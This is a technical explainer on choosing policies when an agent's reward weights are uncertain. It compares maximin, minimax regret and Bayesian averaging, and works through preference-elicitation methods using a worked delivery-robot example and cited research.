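Maximin is the usual rule in research on robust planning, which looks for policies that still work well when the model of the world is partly wrong. Regan and Boutilier argue that maximin produces overly conservative policies when the reward is the uncertain part, because it optimises against the worst reward function even if no other policy would do better under that function. Regret counts a low value against a policy only if another policy would have a higher value under the same reward function. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) also describes regret-based solutions as less conservative.

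Maximin protects against unfavourable weights, not against traffic, and in the robot example it selects the more dangerous route. Choosing C over B raises the guaranteed value by 0.06, from 0.64 to 0.70. But C has a safety score of 0.7 and B has 1.0, so if the user turns out to care only about safety, choosing C loses 0.30 relative to B.

Maximin also depends on where the designer puts the zero of each scale. Suppose the designer measures safety from the riskiest route on the list, which subtracts 0.2 from every safety score. The size of a unit has not changed, so the constraints on the weights stay the same. But the lowest value is now 0.55 for B and 0.50 for C, so maximin now selects B. The regrets do not change, because under any given weights the values of all three routes fall by the same amount.

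This objection has less force when the uncertainty is about the world. If a robot does not know how icy a bridge is, the worst case is a real accident, and its harm is measured on the same scale as everything else. When the uncertainty is about weights, the worst case is a set of weights that gives every route a low score, and the scores may be low only because of where someone set the zero point.

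Salo and Hämäläinen view maximin more favourably. They suggest that more precautionary rules like it may suit high-stakes decisions where major uncertainties prevent a full account of preferences. They also warn that uneven questioning can distort its results. If the analyst has learned little about the weight of one feature, that weight can be very low somewhere in the admissible set, and maximin then penalises whichever option is strongest on that feature. They therefore advise asking about all the features equally thoroughly.

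### Choosing at random

The robot can lower its worst expected regret further by sometimes taking C. Suppose that it takes B with probability p and C otherwise. At the corner (0.5, 0.5, 0), where C is better by 0.10, its expected regret is 0.10p. At (0, 1, 0), where B is better by 0.30, it is 0.30(1 − p). At the remaining corner it is 0.06p, which is never the largest. Raising p increases the expected regret at one corner and reduces it at another, so the best choice makes the two equal:

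0.10p = 0.30(1 − p), so p = 0.75

If the robot takes B three times in four, its expected regret is at most 0.075, compared with 0.10 for always taking B. Randomising does not help under maximin here. If the robot takes B with probability p, the lowest value of the mixture is 0.70 − 0.06p, so a robot following maximin always takes C.

The same pattern appears in research on choosing treatments from uncertain data. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers a treatment whose effect lies between a lower and an upper bound. If both bounds have the same sign, the minimax regret policy gives everyone the better option. If the range includes zero, the policy randomises. If randomising is not allowed, it treats when the sum of the two bounds is positive. For the robot, the advantage of B over C ranges from −0.10 to 0.30, and these bounds add up to 0.20, which again favours B.

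Randomising can also help with maximin in other problems. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, either action alone might never reach the good state. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss reaches it half the time, whatever p is.

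The robot's bound improves only on average. On a day when the coin selects C, the user can still lose 0.30. The figure of 0.075 is more meaningful over many deliveries that share the same unknown weights, because the robot then takes B on three quarters of the trips. Grand-Clément adds that random policies are hard to explain in fields such as healthcare, because they leave part of the decision to a random number generator.

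If the uncertainty will clear up before the robot has to act, the robot can prepare several policies instead of randomising. Lutz and colleagues study cases where people must prepare policies in advance and learn which model is true just before using one. A rescue team, for example, might train for several possible layouts of a disaster area and find out on arrival which roads are blocked. Across their benchmarks, worst-case regret fell most when a second policy was added to the first, often to nearly zero. If the robot had both B and C ready and the user gave exact weights just before departure, the regret would be zero.

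### Minimax regret for policies

A planner cannot check policies one at a time, as it can with routes. An MDP with ten states and five actions has almost ten million policies that assign one action to each state, and infinitely many that randomise. Regan and Boutilier therefore describe each policy by its visitation frequencies f(s, a), where f(s, a) is the total discounted probability of being in state s and taking action a. The policy's value is then r·f, the sum of each state-action pair's reward times its frequency.

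A list of non-negative numbers f describes a possible policy exactly when it satisfies a balance equation for every state s:

Σₐ f(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) f(s′, a′)

The left side is the total frequency of visits to s. On the right, α(s) is the probability of starting there, and the sum over all states s′ and actions a′ counts the discounted arrivals at s. Dividing each f(s, a) by the total for its state gives the policy's probability of taking action a there. The balance equations are linear, so finding the best policy for a known reward is a linear program.

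With an unknown reward in the polytope Cr ≤ d, minimax regret becomes

minimise δ over δ and f
subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every policy g and every reward r with Cr ≤ d,

where f and g both satisfy the balance equations. There are infinitely many constraints, one for each pair of a rival policy and a reward function. Only the corners of the reward polytope matter, together with the best policy at each corner, but there are usually too many of these as well. If the designer knows only a lower and an upper bound on the reward of each of 50 state-action pairs, the polytope has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a quadrillion.

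Regan and Boutilier's algorithm generates only the constraints it needs, by going back and forth between two problems:

1. The master problem finds the policy f with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of rival policies and rewards.
2. The adversary's subproblem takes this f as fixed and searches all admissible rewards and all policies for the pair (g, r) that gives f the most regret.
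3. If this regret is no larger than the δ from the master problem, f is optimal and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it adds the pair to the list and solves the master problem again.

Suppose the algorithm starts with C in the robot's problem. The adversary replies with the weights (0, 1, 0) and the rival B, for a regret of 0.30. With only this pair on the list, solving the master problem gives B and δ = 0. The adversary then replies with (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the rival C, for a regret of 0.10. With both pairs on the list, solving the master problem gives a mixture of three parts B to one part C, and δ = 0.075. The adversary cannot find a regret above 0.075, so the algorithm stops without using the third corner.

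Stopping early also gives lower and upper bounds on the minimax regret. The master problem's δ is a lower bound because the master problem considers only some of the adversary's possible replies. The subproblem gives the upper bound, which is the current policy's true maximum regret. In tests on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, the gap between the bounds shrank quickly in the early rounds.

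The subproblem is the slow part. The adversary chooses the reward r and the rival policy g together, and the objective contains their product r·g. This product is neither linear nor concave, so a solver can't rely on climbing steadily to the best answer. Regan and Boutilier replace it with equations for the value of each state and each action, plus a variable for every state-action pair that equals 1 if the rival takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. A large constant switches off the equations for actions the rival does not take. All the equations are now linear, but in the worst case the solver has to search through a huge number of combinations of the 0-1 variables.

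Maximin avoids this difficulty. Once f is fixed, the adversary chooses only a reward, and r·f is linear in r. Researchers can also solve many maximin problems with uncertain transition probabilities by working backwards one step at a time. This does not seem possible for regret, because it would let the adversary pick a new reward function at every step. That adversary would be too powerful, since the user has one set of preferences, even if the robot does not know what they are.

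With the whole-number variables, Regan and Boutilier could compute exact answers only for small MDPs. When they allowed fractions between 0 and 1 instead, the computation was far faster, and the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%.

### A shortcut through nondominated policies

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, found a way to avoid the whole-number variables. The adversary always picks a rival policy that is optimal for some admissible reward, which they call a nondominated policy, because any other rival would give less regret. If the planner has a list of nondominated policies, it can solve a small linear program for each one to find the reward that favours it most over f.

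This use of the word is stricter than not losing any pairwise comparison. For example, neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) dominates the compromise (0.4, 0.4), but no weights make the compromise the best option. The two meanings agree, apart from ties, once randomised policies are allowed. A fair coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has expected scores of (0.5, 0.5), which dominate (0.4, 0.4).

The πWitness algorithm starts the list with the best policy for an arbitrarily chosen admissible reward. For each policy on the list, it considers every change that takes a different action once in one state and then continues as before. It uses a linear program to search for an admissible reward under which the changed policy beats everything on the list. If there is one, the algorithm finds the best policy for that reward and adds it. The list is complete when no such reward exists for any change to any listed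 policy.

On very small random problems with five actions and three to seven states, computing minimax regret from a finished list took roughly a tenth as long as the whole-number method. The time needed to build the list depends mainly on the number of unknowns in the reward. With two unknowns, the average number of nondominated policies rose only from about 3 to 11 as the number of states went from 4 to 64. With 64 states, Regan and Boutilier got the following averages.

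| Unknowns in the reward | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

This helps when a reward is built from a few weighted features. A larger city map adds states to the robot's problem, but the reward still has only three weights.

An incomplete list of policies can be enough. If, under every admissible reward, some policy on the list comes within ε of the best policy overall, then the policy the planner computes from the list has a maximum regret at most 2ε above the smallest possible. In problems with 256 states and six unknowns, the minimax regret computed from the first 500 policies was within 2% of the true figure. Finding these policies took almost two hours but could be done in advance, and each later calculation of minimax regret took less than half a second.

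*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) presents a faster search. Each nondominated policy is optimal in one region of the reward polytope, and the regions cover the polytope, meeting only at their boundaries. The algorithm moves from each region to its neighbors and finds the best policy in each. Its running time is proportional to the number of these policies, and in the paper's tests it was orders of magnitude faster than πWitness. The robot's triangle has two such regions, one for route B and one for route C. The rank-sum weights, which gave an exact tie between these routes, lie on the boundary between the regions.

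The computation is still hard in general. Xu and Mannor proved that finding a minimax regret policy under an uncertain reward is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large instance. Lutz and colleagues prove the same for finding a deterministic policy when there is a finite list of possible MDPs. Researchers still use the rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, studies approximate versions of it for training agents on varied levels.

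### When a new option changes the choice

Salo and Hämäläinen point out a more basic problem with minimax regret. Suppose there are two features, nothing is known about their weights, and two options score (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.3). If all the weight is on the first feature, the first option scores 0.2 less than the second. If all the weight is on the second feature, the second option scores 0.3 less than the first. Minimax regret therefore picks the first option. Now suppose there is a third option that scores (0.8, 0.1).

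| Option | Maximum regret with two options | Maximum regret with three options |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | – | 0.5 |

The rule now picks (0.6, 0.3). The new option is the worst of the three by this measure, but adding it reverses the order of the other two. Decision analysts call this rank reversal. It is as if a diner switched from chicken to fish on hearing that the kitchen also had beef.

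A defender can say that this is what regret is supposed to do. If the person cares only about the first feature, they could now have had 0.8, so they lose more by settling for 0.4 than they did before. A new option can also cause a reversal only if it is the best under some admissible weights. Otherwise it leaves every regret unchanged, which is why dropping A makes no difference to the choice between B and C. But the diner's behaviour still looks odd, and anyone who controls the list of options could exploit it. For example, a committee member who wants (0.6, 0.3) to win could propose (0.8, 0.1) with no intention of choosing it.

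Maximin, maximax and the central value rule are immune, because the score they give an option doesn't depend on the other options. Choosing the option that is best over the largest share of the weights is not immune. Since the rules can select different options, Salo and Hämäläinen recommend that groups agree on one in advance. Otherwise, members may argue for whichever rule supports their favourite.

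Because maximum regret depends on the list of options, a bound on it may no longer hold when the list changes. If a new footpath raised C's speed score from 0.8 to 1.0, B's maximum regret would double to 0.20, although neither B nor the user's preferences had changed. This matters when the options change often, as they do in allocating donor hearts, where the feasible policies shift with the supply of donors, the patients and clinical practice. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) therefore ask people about hypothetical outcomes and aim to learn weights that can also be applied to policies that do not exist yet.

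Comparing regret under different weights also requires a common unit. The robot's figures rely on the convention that weights sum to 1. For group decisions, Salo and Hämäläinen mention dividing each member's loss by the gap between that member's best and worst options instead. If we treat each admissible weight vector as a member of a group, B's largest relative loss is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, at (0.5, 0.5, 0), and C's is 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, at (0, 1, 0). The robot would then take C. The user's statements and the admissible set are the same under both units, so we can't use them to decide which unit is right.

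Salo and Hämäläinen conclude that anyone who finds rank reversals unacceptable should not use maximum regret to choose between options. They would still calculate it, because it helps people decide whether to keep answering questions. If the robot is about to take B, even perfect knowledge of the user's weights could improve the result by at most 0.10. A user who thinks this is not worth ten more minutes of questions can stop. If the robot were about to take C, the result could improve by up to 0.30, and the questions would be easier to justify.

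Regan and Boutilier build this test into their procedure in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*. In one example, a system prompts people with dementia through washing their hands, and a caregiver has to say how bad a delay is compared with an intrusive prompt. After each answer, the program removes the policies that are no longer optimal for any admissible reward, which leaves room to add others and makes the next calculation more accurate. The questions end when the maximum regret, plus an allowance for approximation error, falls below a level the caregiver can accept.

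## The case for narrowing the set with questions or probabilities

On the third view, the set of admissible rewards is meant to be narrowed, and each of the caregiver's answers narrows it. The user has exact weights, or something close to them, and the set only records what the robot has not yet found out. If the robot can ask questions, it should choose ones that narrow the set substantially with few answers. If it can't, it should give each admissible weight vector a probability and choose the route with the highest average value.

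This requires more from the user than minimax regret does. A bound of 0.10 on B's regret is useful if the user is no longer available, but while the user can still answer questions, one more can give a much lower bound.

### One more question for the robot's user

Suppose the robot asks, "Does safety count at most 1.5 times as much as speed?" A yes adds the constraint w₂ ≤ 1.5w₁, and a no adds w₂ ≥ 1.5w₁. The line w₂ = 1.5w₁ crosses the admissible triangle from (0.333, 0.5, 0.167) to (0.4, 0.6, 0). The table shows how much better C is than B at these two points and at the triangle's corners.

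| Weights | C minus B | Still allowed after |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.06 | yes |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.10 | yes |
| (0.333, 0.5, 0.167) | 0 | either answer |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.02 | either answer |
| (0, 1, 0) | −0.30 | no |

If the answer is yes, C is at least as good as B at every corner of the remaining set, and therefore under every remaining weight vector, so the robot can take C with no regret. If the answer is no, the robot takes B, which is at most 0.02 worse than C.

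The robot can also ask this without mentioning weights. It can offer two equally quiet routes, one with a speed of 0.8 and a safety of 0.4, the other with a speed of 0.2 and a safety of 0.8. On the speed scale used earlier, the first delivery takes 14 minutes and the second takes 26. The user prefers the faster route exactly when 0.6w₁ ≥ 0.4w₂, which is the same inequality.

A yes leaves a third of the triangle and a no leaves two thirds. Other questions divide it differently.

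| Question | Left by yes | Left by no | Largest regret after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does safety count at most 1.5 times as much as speed? | 33% | 67% | 0.02 |
| Does safety count at most twice as much as speed? | 52% | 48% | 0.04 |
| Is C at least as good as B? | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0 |

The second question comes closest to halving the set but leaves the most regret, because its boundary is further from the line where B and C tie. Splitting the set evenly makes sense if the robot will use the weights for many future choices. If only B and C matter, the robot should ask the user which one they prefer. That question is harder to answer when the options are policies that play out over thousands of steps and nobody can picture the results.

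### Choosing where to cut

A yes-or-no answer is not guaranteed to remove more than half of the set, because the user may give the answer that leaves the larger part. Even so, seven perfect halvings would shrink the robot's triangle to less than a hundredth of its area, which is roughly a tenfold gain in precision in both directions. With ten features, the weights can vary in nine directions, and the same gain in each would take about 30 answers.

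*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents an early and influential method for robots, applied to learning how people like a car to drive. Few people can demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or rate one numerically, but most can say which of two they prefer. The program constructs pairs of trajectories that the car could physically follow, then shows the person the pair for which their answer will remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. In simulated driving, it found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories for them.

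If the planner already has a list of candidate policies, it can search the list for the best question to ask. The method in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, 2016) first computes an approximate list of the policies that are best under some weights. It then compares them in pairs and settles as many comparisons as it can by dominance. To choose among the remaining pairs, it draws 1,000 random weight vectors from the admissible set and asks about the pair that splits the vectors most evenly.

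In tests on random MDPs with 128 states and three weights, this took about 16 questions per simulated user, compared with 42 for an earlier method that asked its questions while it was still planning. The two were about equally accurate. Preparing the list took over 50 minutes of computing time, whereas the earlier method needed seven seconds per user, but the same list can be reused for any user.

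Shi and Knox replace the random sampling with a cutting-plane method, a standard tool for finding a point in a convex set. The method works in a loop:

1. Compute a centre of the set of weights that fit all the answers so far.
2. Choose a flat boundary through or near that centre.
3. Construct two imaginary trajectories whose feature totals differ in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and ask which one is better.
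4. Discard the weights on the wrong side, and repeat until the set is small enough.

One candidate for the centre is the analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of the distances to the boundaries. In a triangle, this is the centre of gravity, so for the robot it is (0.30, 0.63, 0.07). Any straight cut through this point removes at least four ninths of the triangle. The question "Does safety count at most 2.1 times as much as speed?" makes one such cut.

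The number of questions is O(n log κ), where n is the number of features and κ = nR/ε. R is the size of the initial box containing the weights, and ε is the error the designer will accept. Because the growth is logarithmic, making ε ten times smaller adds a fixed number of questions per feature, whatever the precision was before.

Each extra feature requires more questions, so it helps to drop redundant features first. Shi and Knox have the designer draw a diagram of which features cause which others, then find the selection that covers the features that matter with the fewest questions. A feature is covered if it is in the selection or if all its direct causes are covered.

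Because the trajectories are imaginary, the designer can make any cut, and can round the numbers or move both trajectories towards familiar situations before showing them to anyone. Shi and Knox also point out that the answers can never conflict. Each cut passes through the inside of the remaining set, so some weights fit whichever answer is given.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of answers, including wrong ones. If the robot's user cares only about safety but says yes to the first question by mistake, the constraint permanently removes the correct weights, (0, 1, 0). Every later answer will fit the remaining weights, so no contradiction will reveal the error. The method finds the user's weights only if the answers are noiseless, meaning that the user always picks the option with the higher reward. Shi and Knox give proofs but report no experiments, so it is an open question how often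 real people would violate this assumption when using their method.

### Learning a reward from imagined trajectories

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) is the most thorough test of imaginary comparisons so far. The usual way to learn a reward from preferences is to train a policy, run it, have people compare the resulting trajectories, update the reward and repeat. This is slow when the simulator needs a lot of compute, and dangerous when the policy controls a patient's insulin doses. The paper's method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), produces a reward before any policy has run.

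EARS begins by having two copies of a language model design the features. One plays a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, following a fixed series of prompts. They list what people might want from the task, keep the objectives that the available data can measure, and write each as a short Python function. For a policy on pandemic lockdowns, the features might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the current rules. The model also guesses the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over a trajectory.

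In the second stage, EARS learns the weights. It draws imaginary trajectories by picking each feature's total at random from its range. The two trajectories in a question differ in at most two features, on the theory that such pairs are easier to judge. For noiseless answers, a linear program then looks for weights between −1 and 1 that satisfy

w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≥ ε

for every pair in which the labeller preferred the first trajectory. Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the lists of feature totals, and ε is 0.0001, which turns "at least as good" into "better". A tie makes the left side equal to 0.

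To choose the next question, EARS solves two more linear programs for each candidate pair to find the lowest and highest values of w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) over all the weights that fit the answers so far. If both values have the same sign, all of these weights rank the pair the same way, so asking about it would rule none of them out, and the pair scores 0. If the signs differ, the score is the gap between the two values. EARS asks about the pair with the highest score. In the robot's case, the value for C against B ranges from −0.30 to 0.10, so the pair scores 0.40. B dominates A, so the value for B against A ranges from 0.05 to 0.80 and the pair scores 0.

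This measure is easy to compute but crude. It depends only on the two extremes, so a pair can score highly even if nearly all the remaining weights rank it the same way. The final linear program can also have many solutions, in which case EARS has no further basis for choosing and uses whichever one the solver returns.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two reference reward functions for each. They ranked 500 trajectories by the learned reward and by the reference reward, then measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order). For comparison, they asked a language model to write the reward function directly.

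In the most practical version of the test, a language model answered the comparisons after reading a description like one a careful person might write. On the first glucose reward, which puts health risks first, agreement rose from 0.27 with direct prompting to 0.85 with EARS. The gains were smaller where direct prompting already did well. Agreement rose from 0.79 to 0.89 on the second glucose reward, from 0.68 to 0.74 on the second pandemic reward, and from 0.94 to 0.95 on the second traffic reward. On the first traffic reward, which balances speed against safe distances, EARS did worse than direct prompting, with agreement close to 0 compared with 0.27.

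Giving the language model a very detailed description, including exchange rates between the objectives, did not solve the problem. On the first glucose reward, direct prompting scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. These are averages of only three runs, which varied a lot, but they give no sign that the exchange rates helped. With the same detailed description, EARS scored 0.84.

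The designed features also mattered. When EARS sampled the simulator's raw variables instead, agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one glucose reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. The answers in that test came from the reference reward with noise added. Many of the raw variables have nothing to do with any objective, and the method wasted its questions on them.

The labels for these comparisons all came from the reference reward or a language model, not from people. The experiments with reference rewards used 1,000 noiseless or 2,000 noisy comparisons, and few people would answer that many. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also leave open whether people can make sense of imagined trajectories that may be physically impossible. Their results are good evidence that comparisons of this kind carry enough information to recover a reward, but much weaker evidence that a doctor could provide that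 information.

### Allowing for mistakes

If the user sometimes answers wrongly, the robot should not discard weights after a single answer. The Bayesian version of this view gives every weight vector a probability and adjusts it after each answer. It needs a model of how people make mistakes, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(user picks φ₁ over φ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(w·φ₁ − w·φ₂)))

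When the two options have equal value, the user picks at random. The larger the difference in value, the more reliably the user picks the better one. The number β measures how reliable the user is overall. After each answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the chance that a user with those weights would have given that answer, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

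To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the robot considers only the three corners of the triangle, each with probability one third, and that β = 10. The robot asks the user to choose between the 14-minute route and the safer 26-minute one.

| Weights | Before | After choosing the faster route | After choosing the safer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
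| (0, 1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

If the user chooses the faster route, C has the higher expected value by 0.08, and if the user chooses the safer one, B is ahead by 0.16. The corner (0, 1, 0) keeps a probability of about 1% even after an answer that counts heavily against it. If the first answer was a mistake, three equally informative answers the other way would therefore bring the robot back to B. No later answers could do so if the robot treated each answer as error-free and ruled out all the weights that conflicted with it.

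The same updating works for other evidence, such as demonstrations and corrections. In a method called inverse reward design, the evidence is a reward function that a designer wrote with particular situations in mind.

Noise also changes which questions are best. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer can be treated as removing a share of each weight vector equal to the probability that vector assigned to the opposite answer. The question in the table removes at least 48% of the total, whichever way the user answers. But a question about two identical routes removes exactly 50%, because every weight vector assigns each answer a probability of one half. A robot that maximised the volume guaranteed to be removed would therefore prefer the question about identical routes, even though the answer gives no information about the weights.

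Information gain avoids this by measuring, in bits, how much an answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the weights. It equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. For the identical routes, these two uncertainties are equal, so the gain is 0. For the question in the table, the gain is 0.38 bits.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) makes the practical case for choosing questions by information gain. Robots that choose questions only to minimise their own uncertainty can ask ones that people find very hard to answer, which leads to wrong answers and indecision. The paper therefore recommends weighing what a correct answer would reveal against the person's ability to give it.

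The robot's user could run into this problem. Under the swing weights from earlier (0.333 on speed, 0.556 on safety and 0.111 on quietness), the faster route in the question is worth just 0.02 less than the safer one. With β = 10, the user would pick the better route only 56% of the time. Narrowing the set makes mistakes more likely, because each new cut passes closer to the user's actual weights, where the two options are nearly tied. A mistake would matter little today, since B and C are also nearly tied under those weights. It could matter more later if the robot used the same answer to choose among other routes.

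### Asking about the right features

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is very little when there are many weights to learn. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls learning from such answers alone very inefficient. Demonstrations contain more information, but good ones are hard to get from people operating a robot, so the paper's method combines demonstrations with yes-or-no answers.

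The demonstrations may cover some features better than others. Someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses comparisons to fill such gaps. The method first diagnoses which features the demonstrations taught well, which they left underspecified, and which are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, treats any weight on the underspecified ones as possible, and starts with weights near zero on the irrelevant ones. It then chooses questions by information gain, so it asks about the underspecified features, where most of the uncertainty lies. It also tells the person which features to focus on.

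In simulations, the new starting point improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that took the demonstrations at face value. In a study of 12 people, who answered ten questions for each task, both the new starting point and the explanations improved the results significantly, and the two worked best together. Participants also found the questions easier with an explanation.

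In simulations with a single underspecified feature, the explanations helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined. If someone attends only to the mug's distance from people, their answers give no information about how to trade that distance against the safety of the laptop. One participant complained of being unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The study was also easier than real use would be, because participants were told the objectives and shown examples of good behaviour, and the robot was given a correct diagnosis.

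Asking users for the reason behind a comparison also makes it more informative. In Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, users say which features decided their choice, and the program infers that the others did not matter. It then adds a second comparison, in which the two options swap scores on the unmentioned features and the user's choice is assumed to stay the same. Suppose the robot's user prefers B to C and mentions only speed and safety. The user should then still prefer B if B and C swapped quietness scores. The original comparison leaves 62.5% of the admissible triangle, and adding the second cuts this to 56%.

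The number of swaps grows with the number of features. On tasks about choosing mushrooms and booking flights, Peng and colleagues needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward, especially when only a few features mattered. In a study with 36 people, those who also explained their choices did not report significantly more effort than those who only compared mushrooms, but with 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Participants applied a scoring rule the researchers gave them, so the results do not show how well people can explain their own preferences.

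### What the probabilities change

At some point the questions stop and the robot has to act on whatever distribution it has. One might expect a robot that is unsure of the weights to act more cautiously than one that has exact weights. If it maximises expected value and will learn nothing more, it does not. For a linear reward,

E[w·μ(π)] = E[w]·μ(π)

where the average is over the possible weight vectors. The policy's feature totals μ(π) do not depend on the weights, so they can move outside the average. The expected value of every policy is therefore its value under the mean weight vector, and the best policy is the one that is best for the mean.

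If every weight vector in the robot's triangle is equally likely, the mean is (0.30, 0.63, 0.07), the same vector that the centroid method gave for the user's two statements. The robot therefore takes B, by 0.763 to 0.717. Only the mean affects this choice, so the Bayesian robot acts just as it would if it were certain of those three weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* also scores trajectories by the mean of the learned distribution.

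Uncertainty can still change what the robot does if it can ask more questions first. If it is about to take B, learning the user's exact weights would improve the result by only 0.0158 on average, because B is usually the right choice anyway. Asking about "one and a half times" would gain 0.0156 of this, while asking about "twice as much" would gain only 0.0130, even though it splits the set more evenly. Even the better question may not be worth the interruption for a single delivery, but over a hundred deliveries it would gain about 1.56, which is more than the value of raising all three features from 0 to 1 on one trip.

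The robot may also act differently if it is averse to risk. One simple rule scores each route by its mean value minus one standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.084 for B and 0.012 for C, so B gets 0.680 and C gets 0.705, and the robot takes C. The earlier objection to maximin also applies here. B's value varies because B scores very well if the user cares mostly about safety, and it is odd to penalize B for this.

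### The mean depends on the scale

Replacing a distribution over weights with its mean involves an unstated assumption about how the weights are scaled. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the user's preferences unchanged, so it should not matter whether the weights sum to 1 or follow some other convention. But the choice of convention can change which preferences the mean represents.

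The robot described earlier gives each of the three corners a probability of one third. If the designer fixes the weight on safety at 1 instead of fixing the sum, the corners become (1, 1, 0.5), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Each corner ranks all possible routes as before and still has a probability of one third. But the mean of the corners is now (0.67, 1, 0.17), which makes B worth 1.30 and C worth 1.32, so the robot switches from B to C.

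| Original weights | C minus B, weights sum to 1 | C minus B, safety weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Average | −0.05 | 0.02 |

The new convention more than doubles the stakes at the first corner, doubles them at the second, and leaves them unchanged at the third, which gives the first two possibilities more influence.

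Boutilier (2003) raised this problem for systems that average over possible utility functions. He found that their decisions are sensitive to how each utility function is represented, and used the axioms of decision theory to work out when such averages make sense. For the robot, requiring the weights to sum to 1 assumes that raising all three features from worst to best matters equally under every admissible weight vector. Fixing the weight on safety assumes this about raising safety alone. The user stated neither assumption, and comparisons between routes cannot show which is right, because a weight vector and all its positive multiples rank the routes identically. To justify the average, the designer needs information beyond the user's rankings that identifies a change worth the same under every candidate reward.

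## The case that the set itself is the objective

The user may have no exact weights, although a designer who averages over the candidates assumes that one of them is the user's. Even after thinking about deliveries for as long as anyone reasonably would, the user may be sure only that safety counts at least as much as speed, and speed at least twice as much as quietness. If the robot then adopts the weights (0.30, 0.63, 0.07), it prefers B to C, although nobody gave it that preference. On the fourth view, there is no exact exchange rate to discover, and the triangle of admissible weights already describes everything the user wants.

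The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in 1969 that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if Berlin was right, a single utility function for an AI has to weight such values arbitrarily, switch between conflicting orderings from one context to the next, or leave some values out. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, locates the problem in the options rather than the values. A shopper may be able to rank every basket of apples and oranges, even though the fruits differ in kind. So the difference between speed and safety is no evidence for the fourth view, which requires that the user have no ranking between particular routes.

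### Three users who will not choose

A user who shrugs when asked to choose between routes B and C may have exact weights that favour one but not have worked this out. They may also find the routes equally good, or they may neither prefer one nor find them equally good, which philosophers call a preferential gap. Improving one route slightly and asking again can distinguish a tie from a gap.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, illustrates this small-improvement test with two pots that each hold ten $1 bills. Someone who is indifferent between the pots will take whichever one gets an eleventh bill. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. If the egg and the album were equally good, the egg with a dollar would be better than the album, because it is better than the egg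 alone.

In the robot example, suppose C improves by 0.02 on every feature. Its value then rises by 0.02 under any weights that sum to 1.

| The user's weights | B against C | B against the improved C |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly (0.333, 0.556, 0.111), but the user doesn't know this | B is better by 0.011 | C is better by 0.009 |
| Exactly (0.333, 0.5, 0.167) | Equal | C is better by 0.02 |
| Nothing beyond the two statements | No preference | No preference |

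In the last row, the improved C beats B by 0.08 and 0.12 at two corners of the triangle and loses by 0.28 at (0, 1, 0). The original C would have to gain 0.30 on every feature to be at least as good as B under all admissible weights. B would have to gain 0.10 on every feature to be at least as good as the original C under all of them.

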